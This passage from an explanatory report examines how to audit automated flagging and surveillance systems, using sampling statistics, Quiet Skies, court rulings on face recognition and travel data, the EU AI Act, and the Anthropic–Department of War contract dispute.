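The history of the threshold matters because an audit covers only the settings in use when its sample was taken. For example, a sample taken before Meta lowered its thresholds for the Palestinian territories would have been a poor guide to later removals.

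Finally, she needs a record of what followed each flag, so that she can distinguish posts that a second reader dismissed from posts that led to a search. A log of who entered which names would also be the best way to catch someone like the mayor's aide.

### How large a sample?

If a share *p* of *n* sampled flags is wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If 120 of 400 sampled flags are wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. If the system raised 200,000 flags that year, between 51,000 and 69,000 of them were probably wrong. The margin would be almost the same for two million flags, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600 flags.

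The margin of error is much wider for a small group. If only 20 of the 400 flags concern posts in Palestinian Arabic and 10 of those are wrong, the margin for that dialect is 22 percentage points, so the true share of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The auditor should take a separate, larger sample from any group she is worried about.

It is also easy to read too much into a clean result. Suppose she takes 1,000 random posts about protests and finds that the system flagged none of them. If the true rate of flagging is *r*, the chance of this result is

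(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰

which drops below 5% only when *r* is above about 0.3%. The true rate could therefore still be 0.3%, and among ten million protest posts that would be 30,000 flags. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* clean results is 3/*n*, so she would need 100,000 clean posts to bring the limit down to 300 flags.

Missed threats are harder to find than wrongful flags because they are rare. If one unflagged post in 100,000 is a threat, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. An auditor can improve the chances by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, and can then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

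### Why appeals mislead

Successful appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, even though the operator already has the numbers, because the people who appeal are not a random selection. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 3,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wronged users and 1% of the others appeal, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, 300 of the 370 appeals succeed. The true error rate is 30%, but successful appeals make up 3% of removals and about 81% of appeals, so neither figure is a good estimate of it.

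| Removals | Number | Appeals | Posts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct | 7,000 | 70 | 0 |

The true error share is 30%, but a campaigner could correctly say that 81% of appeals succeed, and the platform could correctly say that it had to reverse only 3% of its removals.

Whether people appeal also depends on their language, their free time and how much they fear attention. People who don't know they were flagged can't appeal, so a secret watchlist would receive no appeals no matter how accurate it was.

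Appeals are much better evidence when many concern the same item, as with the Colombian police cartoon. They also arrive within days, while an audit may take months. An operator should therefore use appeals to detect problems early and random samples to measure them.

### Appeals and data under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform has to cooperate, but the decision does not bind the platform. As a measure of accuracy, the results have the same weakness as other appeals, perhaps to a greater degree, because only the most determined users go that far.

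The Act also requires all but the smallest platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each removal. These statements go into a public database, which holds billions of them. Each one lists the rule the platform applied and whether software found the post or made the decision. Researchers can use the database to see, for example, whether a company is automating more of its terrorism removals. But the statements don't include the posts, so nobody can use them alone to check whether a removal was right.

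Researchers need data from inside the companies to do that. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request it from the largest platforms and search engines if they are studying risks to society. These rules don't apply to police forces or intelligence agencies, because the Act regulates online services.

### Two audits from outside

BSR could study Meta's internal data because Meta had hired it. Researchers without that access have to work with what a company makes publicly available, and two recent studies show how much they can learn from it.

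*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, each collected ten minutes after it appeared. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet in samples totalling 540,000 against Twitter's own rule on hateful conduct. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Depending on the statistical model, hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable tweets, while for scams the difference was 29 points.

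This is strong evidence that Twitter missed most hate speech. It is weaker evidence about wrongful removals, because some tweets may have disappeared because their authors deleted them, and any tweet that Twitter removed within ten minutes never entered the sample. The researchers could be sure that Twitter was responsible only when it had suspended the account, as it had for 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

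Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could have done better. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifiers scored highest. But hateful tweets are so rare that only about one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, so removing the whole group automatically would delete a great deal of lawful speech. The researchers recommend using the scores to decide which tweets people review first. In their simulation, reviewers at the staffing levels Twitter had reported could have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, but Arabic would have remained "effectively unmoderated".

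The other study, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), followed language models over time. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, including 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Every two weeks, in English and Chinese, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the passages. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation software. Because the text was neutral, a refusal was unlikely to be a reaction to abusive wording.

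The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's systems, often did so for topics sensitive in China. The repeated tests also found unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing some about abortion pills.

Outsiders rarely see a company's threshold history. Repeated tests can recover part of it, but they can't show why a setting changed. With 52 topic categories and 26 rounds a year, about 68 comparisons for each model would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so a sudden jump needs a second test before anyone accuses a company of censorship. Both GPT models are now old, but the same method works on any system that accepts outside text, which rules out an airport watchlist.

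### Quiet Skies

On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. He was not on the US government's main terrorist watchlist. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, responded with rules to flag travellers who might be dangerous but were on no watchlist. A rule might select people of a certain age arriving from a certain country. Under one group of rules, called Quiet Skies, the TSA also searched these people more thoroughly on later domestic flights. From March 2018, air marshals followed them on board and noted whether they fidgeted, sweated or stared.

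*Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the TSA wrote and tested the rules. TSA officials estimated that about 90% of rule changes took effect on verbal approval, with the paperwork written afterwards. The procedures allowed this in urgent circumstances, but they could recall only one such occasion in three years. As a result, the TSA's lawyers reviewed most rules only after passengers had been searched under them.

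A second audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, published in November 2020, found that the TSA had never set goals that would show whether Quiet Skies worked. HSToday reports that the audit also found air marshals had used passengers' data for surveillance for about a year while the TSA's privacy guidance still prohibited it. Software faults had also kept people on the list after they should have been removed. GAO had described one that affected 808 passengers.

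The TSA agreed to create an oversight council and performance measures, but insisted that the programme made flying safer. Its main evidence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020), was that 58 people whom Quiet Skies had selected were added to the terrorist watchlist between 2014 and 2020. The TSA said this made them about 30 times more likely than a random passenger to be a high risk.

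Like the NSA's test of SKYNET, that figure measures agreement with official suspicion. Following someone through airports produces reports about him, and those reports may help put him on a watchlist. Thirty times a tiny risk is also still small. If one in 100,000 ordinary passengers ends up on the watchlist, the higher rate is about one in 3,300.

The TSA could have run a fairer test, because it also selects some passengers at random for the same thorough search. It could have compared how often its officers found weapons or other banned items on those passengers and on the ones its rules flagged. If the rates were the same, the rules would be no better than random selection at finding such items at the checkpoint. GAO urged the TSA to use its search results, and officials replied that they would have to work out what comparison group made sense.

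### The end of the programme

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. The House Oversight Committee (2025), in a letter from its Republican chairman, said the programme cost $200 million a year and had not prevented a single terrorist incident. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good programme might have stopped none, so this record is limited evidence against Quiet Skies. Auditors had criticised the programme five years earlier for having no measure of success, which was a better reason to close it.

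Noem also called Quiet Skies a political tool of the Biden administration. The best-known example was Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had become a Trump supporter. Air marshals followed her on at least five flights in 2024. At a hearing in September 2025, a lawyer for several air marshals said that officials had added her to the program on 23 July, the day after she criticised Kamala Harris on television. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program* (2026) contains his testimony.

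The committee's Democrats replied that, according to the TSA's own records, an automated rule had first selected Gabbard on 20 July, two days before the interview (HSGAC Minority, 2025). A man on the terrorist watchlist had booked her flight, and his contact details were in her reservation. The TSA, by then under Trump, said that no official had influenced the selection. If those dates are right, the interview can't have caused the flag, which would instead have resulted from an overbroad rule that treated a shared phone number or email address as grounds for surveillance.

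A separate watchlist provides better evidence of a political problem. Mark Crowder, an air marshal, testified that in 2021 he saw at work that his wife, Christine, was listed as a domestic terrorist for entering the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January. He said that she had attended Trump's rally and gone back to her hotel. Marshals carried out about 13 surveillance missions on her before April 2023. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department later acknowledged putting several dozen participants in that day's protests on a watchlist without evidence of wrongdoing.

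Christine Crowder was searched many times, but she learned why only because of her husband's job. His lawyer said that neither the inspector general nor the office that handles whistleblowers' complaints had properly investigated. Auditors might have found her case and others like it much sooner by checking a random sample of the list against the evidence for each entry.

Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, also said the TSA's rules had selected three current members of Congress, all Republicans. Two of the four selections he cited dated from Trump's first term. The TSA had no complete record of the politicians it had selected and had searched for them by hand, so it could not rule out others. Without a complete count for both parties, the three names are not evidence for or against bias. The allegation that a Democratic senator's husband received an exemption is another reason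 to audit exemptions as well as flags.

### Auditors whom the government can dismiss

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after September 11 to check that counterterrorism policies respected people's rights. Its five members come from both parties and serve six-year terms. In 2024 the ACLU and Brennan Center for Justice told the board that nobody else in the executive branch could independently examine national security agencies' use of AI. They asked it to investigate traveller screening, among other subjects.

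In January 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board could then no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled in their favour. He warned that a board whose members the president could remove at will would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (Newsday). The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his executive authority. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling in July and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one.

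That decision came on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against companies. The privacy board only investigates and advises, which may be its best argument for different treatment. In November, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) still urged the appeals court to protect the board.

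There is a democratic case for the president's position, since voters can remove him but not a board member. But the power to dismiss auditors makes their clean reports less credible. Suppose that half of all programmes have a serious problem. A secure auditor finds and reports it in eight cases out of ten, while one who fears for her job reports it in only two. Neither reports a problem that doesn't exist. A clean report from the secure auditor lowers the chance of a serious problem from 50% to 17%, while one from the fearful auditor lowers it only to 44%.

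The Department of Homeland Security's own civil-rights office was weaker from the beginning, because it belonged to the department it was supposed to check. It was one of the offices that reviewed the Quiet Skies rules every few months. The TSA revised one rule after a reviewer questioned why it treated a particular travel pattern as risky, but the reviews did not lead to a proper test of whether the rules worked. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's staff, saying that the office obstructed immigration enforcement. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat at the Quiet Skies hearing, said that both the office and the privacy board had been "gutted".

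GAO is harder to silence because it works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. But it can only recommend changes, and it depends on Congress to take an interest. Peters complained that the committee was investigating a programme that had already ended while neglecting the current administration. The government can't dismiss academic researchers, but they can lose access to their data. Tonneau and colleagues could do their study because Twitter gave outsiders broad access to public tweets. That access ended after Elon Musk bought the company.

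### How much needs to stay secret?

The TSA has good reason to hide its rules. A terrorist group that knew them could recruit people who didn't match. Even without knowing them, it could send each member on a harmless trip and then use the ones who weren't searched. Random searches make this harder, because a traveller can't tell whether she was selected by a rule or at random.

These risks don't justify hiding the rules from an auditor with a security clearance. GAO's staff examined the list of rules in 2019 and published serious criticisms of the programme without revealing the intelligence behind it. The main disadvantage of this kind of audit is that the public has to trust an auditor who can't show all of her evidence. The agency may also insist on removing too much from the published report. The published version of the inspector general's audit leaves out how travellers got off the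 Quiet Skies list, which is what someone wrongly on it would most want to know.

Publishing rules after a delay would help outsiders look for wrongful flags with less risk of helping attackers. TSA officials told GAO that they tried to base every rule on intelligence no more than a year old and dropped rules when the intelligence went out of date. A rule dropped three years ago should be of little use to an attacker, but a lawyer could still check whether it had covered lawful activity. Some old rules might expose an informant or a method that analysts still use, and a reviewer with a security clearance could withhold those individually.

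Agencies don't need to delay releasing other information. The ACLU and the Brennan Center want them to disclose that a system exists, what it is for, roughly how it works and which legal rules govern it, even when the details are secret. An agency could also publish the share of sampled flags that were wrong and the sample size. It would have a better reason to delay publishing the miss rate, since a high one might encourage an attacker.

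## Legal and institutional limits on the operators

An auditor who finds wrongful flags usually can't make the operator stop, but courts, legislatures and software suppliers sometimes can. They sometimes object even when the flags are accurate. In 2023, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over its use of face recognition, which had apparently identified the right man.

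### A protest on the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Officers from a police anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, a messaging service, and identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, because he had not told the authorities in advance that his demonstration would use a "quickly (de)assembled object".

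The police never explained how they had identified Glukhin, and Russian law did not require them to record their use of face recognition. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, partly because nothing else explained how quickly they had identified him and partly because the Russian government did not deny it when asked. American judges were much less willing to draw such inferences for Zaidan and Kareem, who sued over the supposed kill list without access to the government's records.

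The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had not blocked anyone's way, caused damage or threatened anyone, so they found no "pressing social need" to identify him, no matter how accurate the software was. They also objected that Russian law let police process biometric data for any offence, however minor. They required the strongest justification for live face recognition, which the police had allegedly used to find him on the metro.

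Cocito (2024) reads the ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* as leaving room for police to use face recognition if the law contains detailed rules and adequate safeguards. The judges accepted that fighting terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification.

The European Court of Human Rights ruling had no visible effect in Russia, which had stopped replying to the court in March 2022 and left the European Convention on Human Rights that September. Moscow had about 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in 2017 and more than 220,000 in 2022. The ruling is more useful in the 46 countries that still belong to the Convention, where people can cite it against their own governments.

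### Hungary's ban on Pride

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament took a single day to pass a law banning Pride marches. The same law let police use face recognition for any infraction, even jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Previously they could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. People who attended a banned event risked fines of up to €550, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance*, and organisers risked up to a year in prison. The government said it was protecting children.

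Hungary already had the matching software, so parliament only had to change the list of offences. It defined the offence too broadly, and software that correctly identified every marcher would have done exactly what parliament intended.

Up to 200,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, according to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*. The police later said they would not fine the marchers, because conflicting public statements had left people unsure whether the march was legal. Prosecutors did charge the city's mayor over his part in organising it. The size of the crowd may also have protected the marchers. If each fine took half an hour of a clerk's time, 200,000 fines would occupy about 55 clerks for a year, unless the government also automated the fines.

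Viktor Orbán, whose government had introduced the law, lost the April 2026 election. That month the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions on portraying homosexuality to children, which were behind the Pride ban, violated EU law. *Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reported that police approved the next march and tens of thousands of people joined it on 27 June.

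The new government supported the march but did not immediately repeal the ban, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* (2026). Equaldex's user-edited page *Censorship of LGBT issues in Hungary* indicates that parliament has since approved changes, but it is unclear whether they remove the power to use face recognition. If they don't, a later government could use it without asking parliament again.

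### What software may do with travel and police records

Courts have also restricted how the software works. Airlines in the EU must send booking details, such as names, payment methods and luggage, to national units that check them against watchlists and "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. The Belgian group Ligue des droits humains challenged this system, and in June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice let it continue but narrowed it considerably.

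The court barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention and review. Criteria that change in this way are not "pre-determined". The court also feared that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had selected a traveller, which would make it hard for her to challenge the decision.

The ban also guards against a feedback loop. Suppose the software gives extra points to passengers from one city who pay in cash. Officers search more of these passengers and therefore find more smugglers among them. The software then adds more points, even if smuggling is no more common among them than among other passengers. Under the ruling, an analyst could apparently use machine learning to suggest a rule, as long as she reviewed it and finalized its wording before anyone applied it.

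A person must also check every match. The court cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 at least five in six of the people the automated checks flagged were false matches. The criteria must take account of evidence in a traveller's favour as well as evidence against them. The original law let countries keep everyone's data for five years, but after the ruling they may keep it beyond six months only for passengers with some objective link to terrorism or serious crime.

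In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on software that searches across police databases. Police in the state of Hesse used a Palantir product, hessenDATA, to connect records that they had kept apart, including some about witnesses and victims. The court held that connecting lawfully collected records can be a new intrusion, because the software may reveal things about a person that no single record contains. The more data the police combine and the more powerful their methods, the stronger their reason must be. For the most intrusive analysis, they need signs of a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty, a standard that a planned sit-in would fall far short of.

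The court struck down a similar law in Hamburg and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to fix its own. Hesse rewrote the law and kept the software, though the ruling limited the reasons for using it.

### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, six weeks before Hungary passed its Pride law. They forbid police to use live face recognition in public places except to find missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours.

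Marching in a banned parade fits none of these exceptions. But Hungary's law allowed police to match still images from recordings, and campaigners had to argue that this would be fast enough to count as live. The Act treats slower matching as "high-risk" and allows it under conditions, including that police request approval within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to an offence.

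Even that duty has not begun, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for biometrics, migration, asylum and border control will now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay also covers duties to manage risks, keep logs and have people oversee the system. The new bans that started on 2 December 2026 do little for protesters. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

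| Use of AI | Position under the Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions that need approval |
| Matching faces in recorded footage of a protest | Allowed; the duty to seek approval starts in December 2027 |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned |
| Inferring political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from faces or other biometric data | Banned, with an exception for sorting lawfully acquired data |
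| Any of these, exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

The exemption in the last row is the largest gap. It depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies. If police also use the system to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act applies to that use. But a government that regards its critics as a danger to the state has an obvious reason to call its monitoring of them national security. The European Convention has no such exemption. A government can cite national security to justify an intrusion, but it must convince the judges that the intrusion was necessary.

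### Why it is hard to sue in the United States

In the late 1960s the US Army gathered information about civilian protests, much of it from newspapers and agents who went to public meetings, and stored it in a data bank. Arlo Tatum, an antiwar activist, and others sued, arguing that the surveillance frightened people out of protesting. In Laird v. Tatum (1972) the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that they had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one, and that fear of what the Army might do with the information was not enough.

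Surveillance harms most people mainly through its chilling effect, so this rule makes many programmes very hard to challenge. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Court used similar reasoning against lawyers, journalists and campaigners who believed that the NSA was intercepting their calls to people abroad but could not prove it because the targets were secret. The professors and students who challenged the visa policy could sue because the government had publicly arrested people for similar speech.

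Plaintiffs who get past this obstacle may still face the state secrets privilege, which ended Kareem's case in the trial court. The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege in FBI v. Fazaga (2022). Three Muslim men in California had sued the FBI over an informant who recorded people in mosques, and argued that surveillance law required a judge to examine the secret evidence in private. The Court held unanimously that this procedure did not replace the privilege.

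The government has a real interest in keeping its surveillance targets secret, because a terrorist could sue just to find out whether he was one. A judge could protect that secrecy by examining the records privately and still rule on whether the surveillance was lawful, but the plaintiff would have to trust a process he could not see.

In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a No Fly List lawsuit to continue after the government had removed the plaintiff from the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents told him in Sudan in 2010 that he was on the list and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant at his mosque. He refused, and sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 without explanation, then argued that the case was moot. The Court found that the government's promise not to relist him on the information then available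 did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque.

Because of this ruling, an agency can't always avoid a judgment by taking the person who sues off the list. But the Court did not decide whether Fikre should have been listed, and he needed 11 years just to establish that his case could continue. Suing would be harder for someone whom an agency has secretly flagged for extra searches, because that person, unlike Fikre, wouldn't know about it.

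### When a supplier says no

Companies can also limit how customers use their products. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

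According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. It repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

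The Department said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But it objected to letting a company decide what the military could do. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. If the company did not, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government, or use emergency powers to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

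Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She thought officials did not really fear sabotage, because days before the designation Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and the Department kept negotiating a contract afterwards.

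In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. The Department had pointed to Anthropic's ability to change its models, and to an occasion when an executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but read the law as covering anyone who might alter a product so that it failed to do what the military needed. It also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

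Judge Henderson, who had written the ruling against Kareem, dissented. She thought the law was about deceptive acts and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts interpreted different definitions, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's finding of retaliation is easier to accept for the wider measures, since a fear of faulty software can't explain why a defence contractor should stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The appeals court considered the narrower question of whether the Department could keep Claude out of its own systems, and a military has good reason to avoid software whose supplier might object to how it is used.

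On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant the request. Until it acts, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. The dispute may have restrained other companies more than it restrained the government, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's terms ever stopped any surveillance.

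### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of Trump's order, permitting use of its system for "all lawful purposes". After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording on 2 March barring the Department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans inside the United States. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the ban covers tracking people with data bought from commercial brokers, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new language.

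OpenAI's written terms are weaker but may be easier to enforce. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, controls its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It also says that its contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms.

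The word "intentionally" is open to dispute. An analyst who collected posts by 50,000 Americans while looking for foreign agitators could say he had not intended to monitor the Americans. OpenAI's software would have to detect what he was doing from his requests, and it could make the same kinds of mistake as any other classifier.

Neither company's terms for the Defense Department would have helped the people whom immigration agents photographed in Maine. Those agents work for the Department of Homeland Security, which buys monitoring software from other suppliers, such as Zignal and ZeroFox.

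### Should a company have a veto?

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company could also use the same power for bad reasons, such as protecting a foreign customer, and a new owner could suddenly change its terms.

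However, Anthropic refused to supply its product for two purposes, and the Department could still pursue them with another company's product. Both sides and both courts accepted that the Department could choose another supplier. A refusal becomes a veto only if there is no substitute, or if the company can switch off software soldiers already rely on. A hidden ability to switch it off would be very hard to defend, even if the company's motives were good.

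A supplier's refusal is also a weak protection, because substitutes usually exist. If ten companies could do the work and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one agreed. An agency could also run a model that anyone can download, with no supplier to object. And if the government can punish companies that refuse, fewer will refuse. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

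In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues that Congress should set limits on surveillance, rather than leaving them to private contract negotiations. Legislation is the better approach because a statute is public and applies whichever supplier an agency uses. It also answers the objection that an unelected company would be setting the limits. But Congress has not passed such a statute. Until it does, a company should be free to state its limits before it signs a contract, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere without punishing the company.

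### Designs that might outlast a government

Legislators can also draft a statute to anticipate a hostile operator, someone who takes over an agency and wants to use its systems against critics. Such an operator can get around each of the usual safeguards.

| Safeguard | How a hostile operator could defeat it |
|---|---|
| An expiry date on the power | Persuade the legislature to renew it |
| Approval from a court before each use | Describe critics as suspects, or don't ask |
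| Deletion after a fixed time | Stop deleting |
| One body defines threats and another acts | Appoint loyal people to run both |
| Not collecting the data | Start collecting it, or buy it |

**Expiry dates** force a legislature to vote again, which helps if the facts have become public by then. In 2015 part of the Patriot Act was about to expire, two years after Snowden revealed that the NSA was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris that November, the French government declared a temporary state of emergency, and within weeks police had used it to put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest. Parliament still renewed the emergency six times, then moved versions of several of its powers into ordinary law.

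**Approval from a court** works best for decisions about particular people. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government needed a warrant to tap the phones of domestic groups it considered dangerous. The UN's human rights office recommends that an independent body, preferably a court, authorise any use of face recognition at protests. But a judge can't review eight billion posts a day one by one, so for systems on that scale she would have to approve the definition of a threat and the search terms.

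Judges may also approve nearly every request. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance refused 11 of roughly 34,000 requests, though officials may have withdrawn or improved weak ones before it ruled. After September 11, the Bush administration bypassed that court for some of its wiretapping, and the public did not find out for four years. A warrant requirement can't prevent officials from bypassing the court, but it makes the surveillance plainly illegal when they do, which gives officials a reason to refuse and courts a rule to enforce later.

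**Deletion rules** limit what a hostile operator inherits. Suppose an agency photographs a million faces a year. If it keeps them for fifteen years, as the Department of Homeland Security does with pictures from its agents' app, a director who takes over after fifteen years inherits 15 million photographs. If it deletes them after 30 days, he inherits about 82,000. He can order his staff to stop deleting, but he can't recover photographs of people who marched two years before he arrived. The agency should still keep a log of its searches, because deletion can destroy evidence that a wrongly flagged person needs.

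When one body defines threats and another acts on them, the second can refuse to act. Germany's domestic intelligence agency can't arrest people or search their homes, a rule that goes back to the Allies' wish to prevent another Gestapo. Most German police also answer to the 16 states, so no single minister controls both the agency and the police.

Separation fails if one side defers to the other, as the State Department did when Homeland Security referred foreign students to it. It also fails if the operator controls the reviewers. In a 1985 settlement, New York's police agreed to get a panel's approval before investigating political activity, but two of the panel's three members were police officials. After September 11 a judge let the police drop that requirement, and officers then monitored mosques and Muslim student groups. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit that mapped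 Muslim neighbourhoods had produced no terrorism leads in six years. An independent panel within the US federal government would now be hard to protect, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of such bodies.

Not collecting the data is the only one of these safeguards that works at first even if a hostile operator controls the courts and the legislature. A promise of confidentiality is weaker, as the 1940 US census shows. The law protected people's answers when they gave them, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The following year, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later documented, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The bureau would have had no such list to give if the census had not asked about race.

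The protection isn't permanent, because a government can build a new system. Moscow built its network of live face-recognition cameras in about five years. But buying cameras and hiring staff costs money and attracts attention, whereas Hungary's parliament needed only one day to allow the use of an existing system against marchers.

If an agency never collects certain data, it also can't use that data to find a bomber. It loses less if it forgoes only data on people it has no reason to suspect. London's police, for example, use live face recognition to look for people on a watchlist, and almost immediately delete the biometric data of everyone else who walks past. They can still catch a wanted man in a crowd, but a later government could not use the deleted data to find out who was standing next to him. Deletion would not stop that government from adding the organisers of the next march to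 the watchlist.
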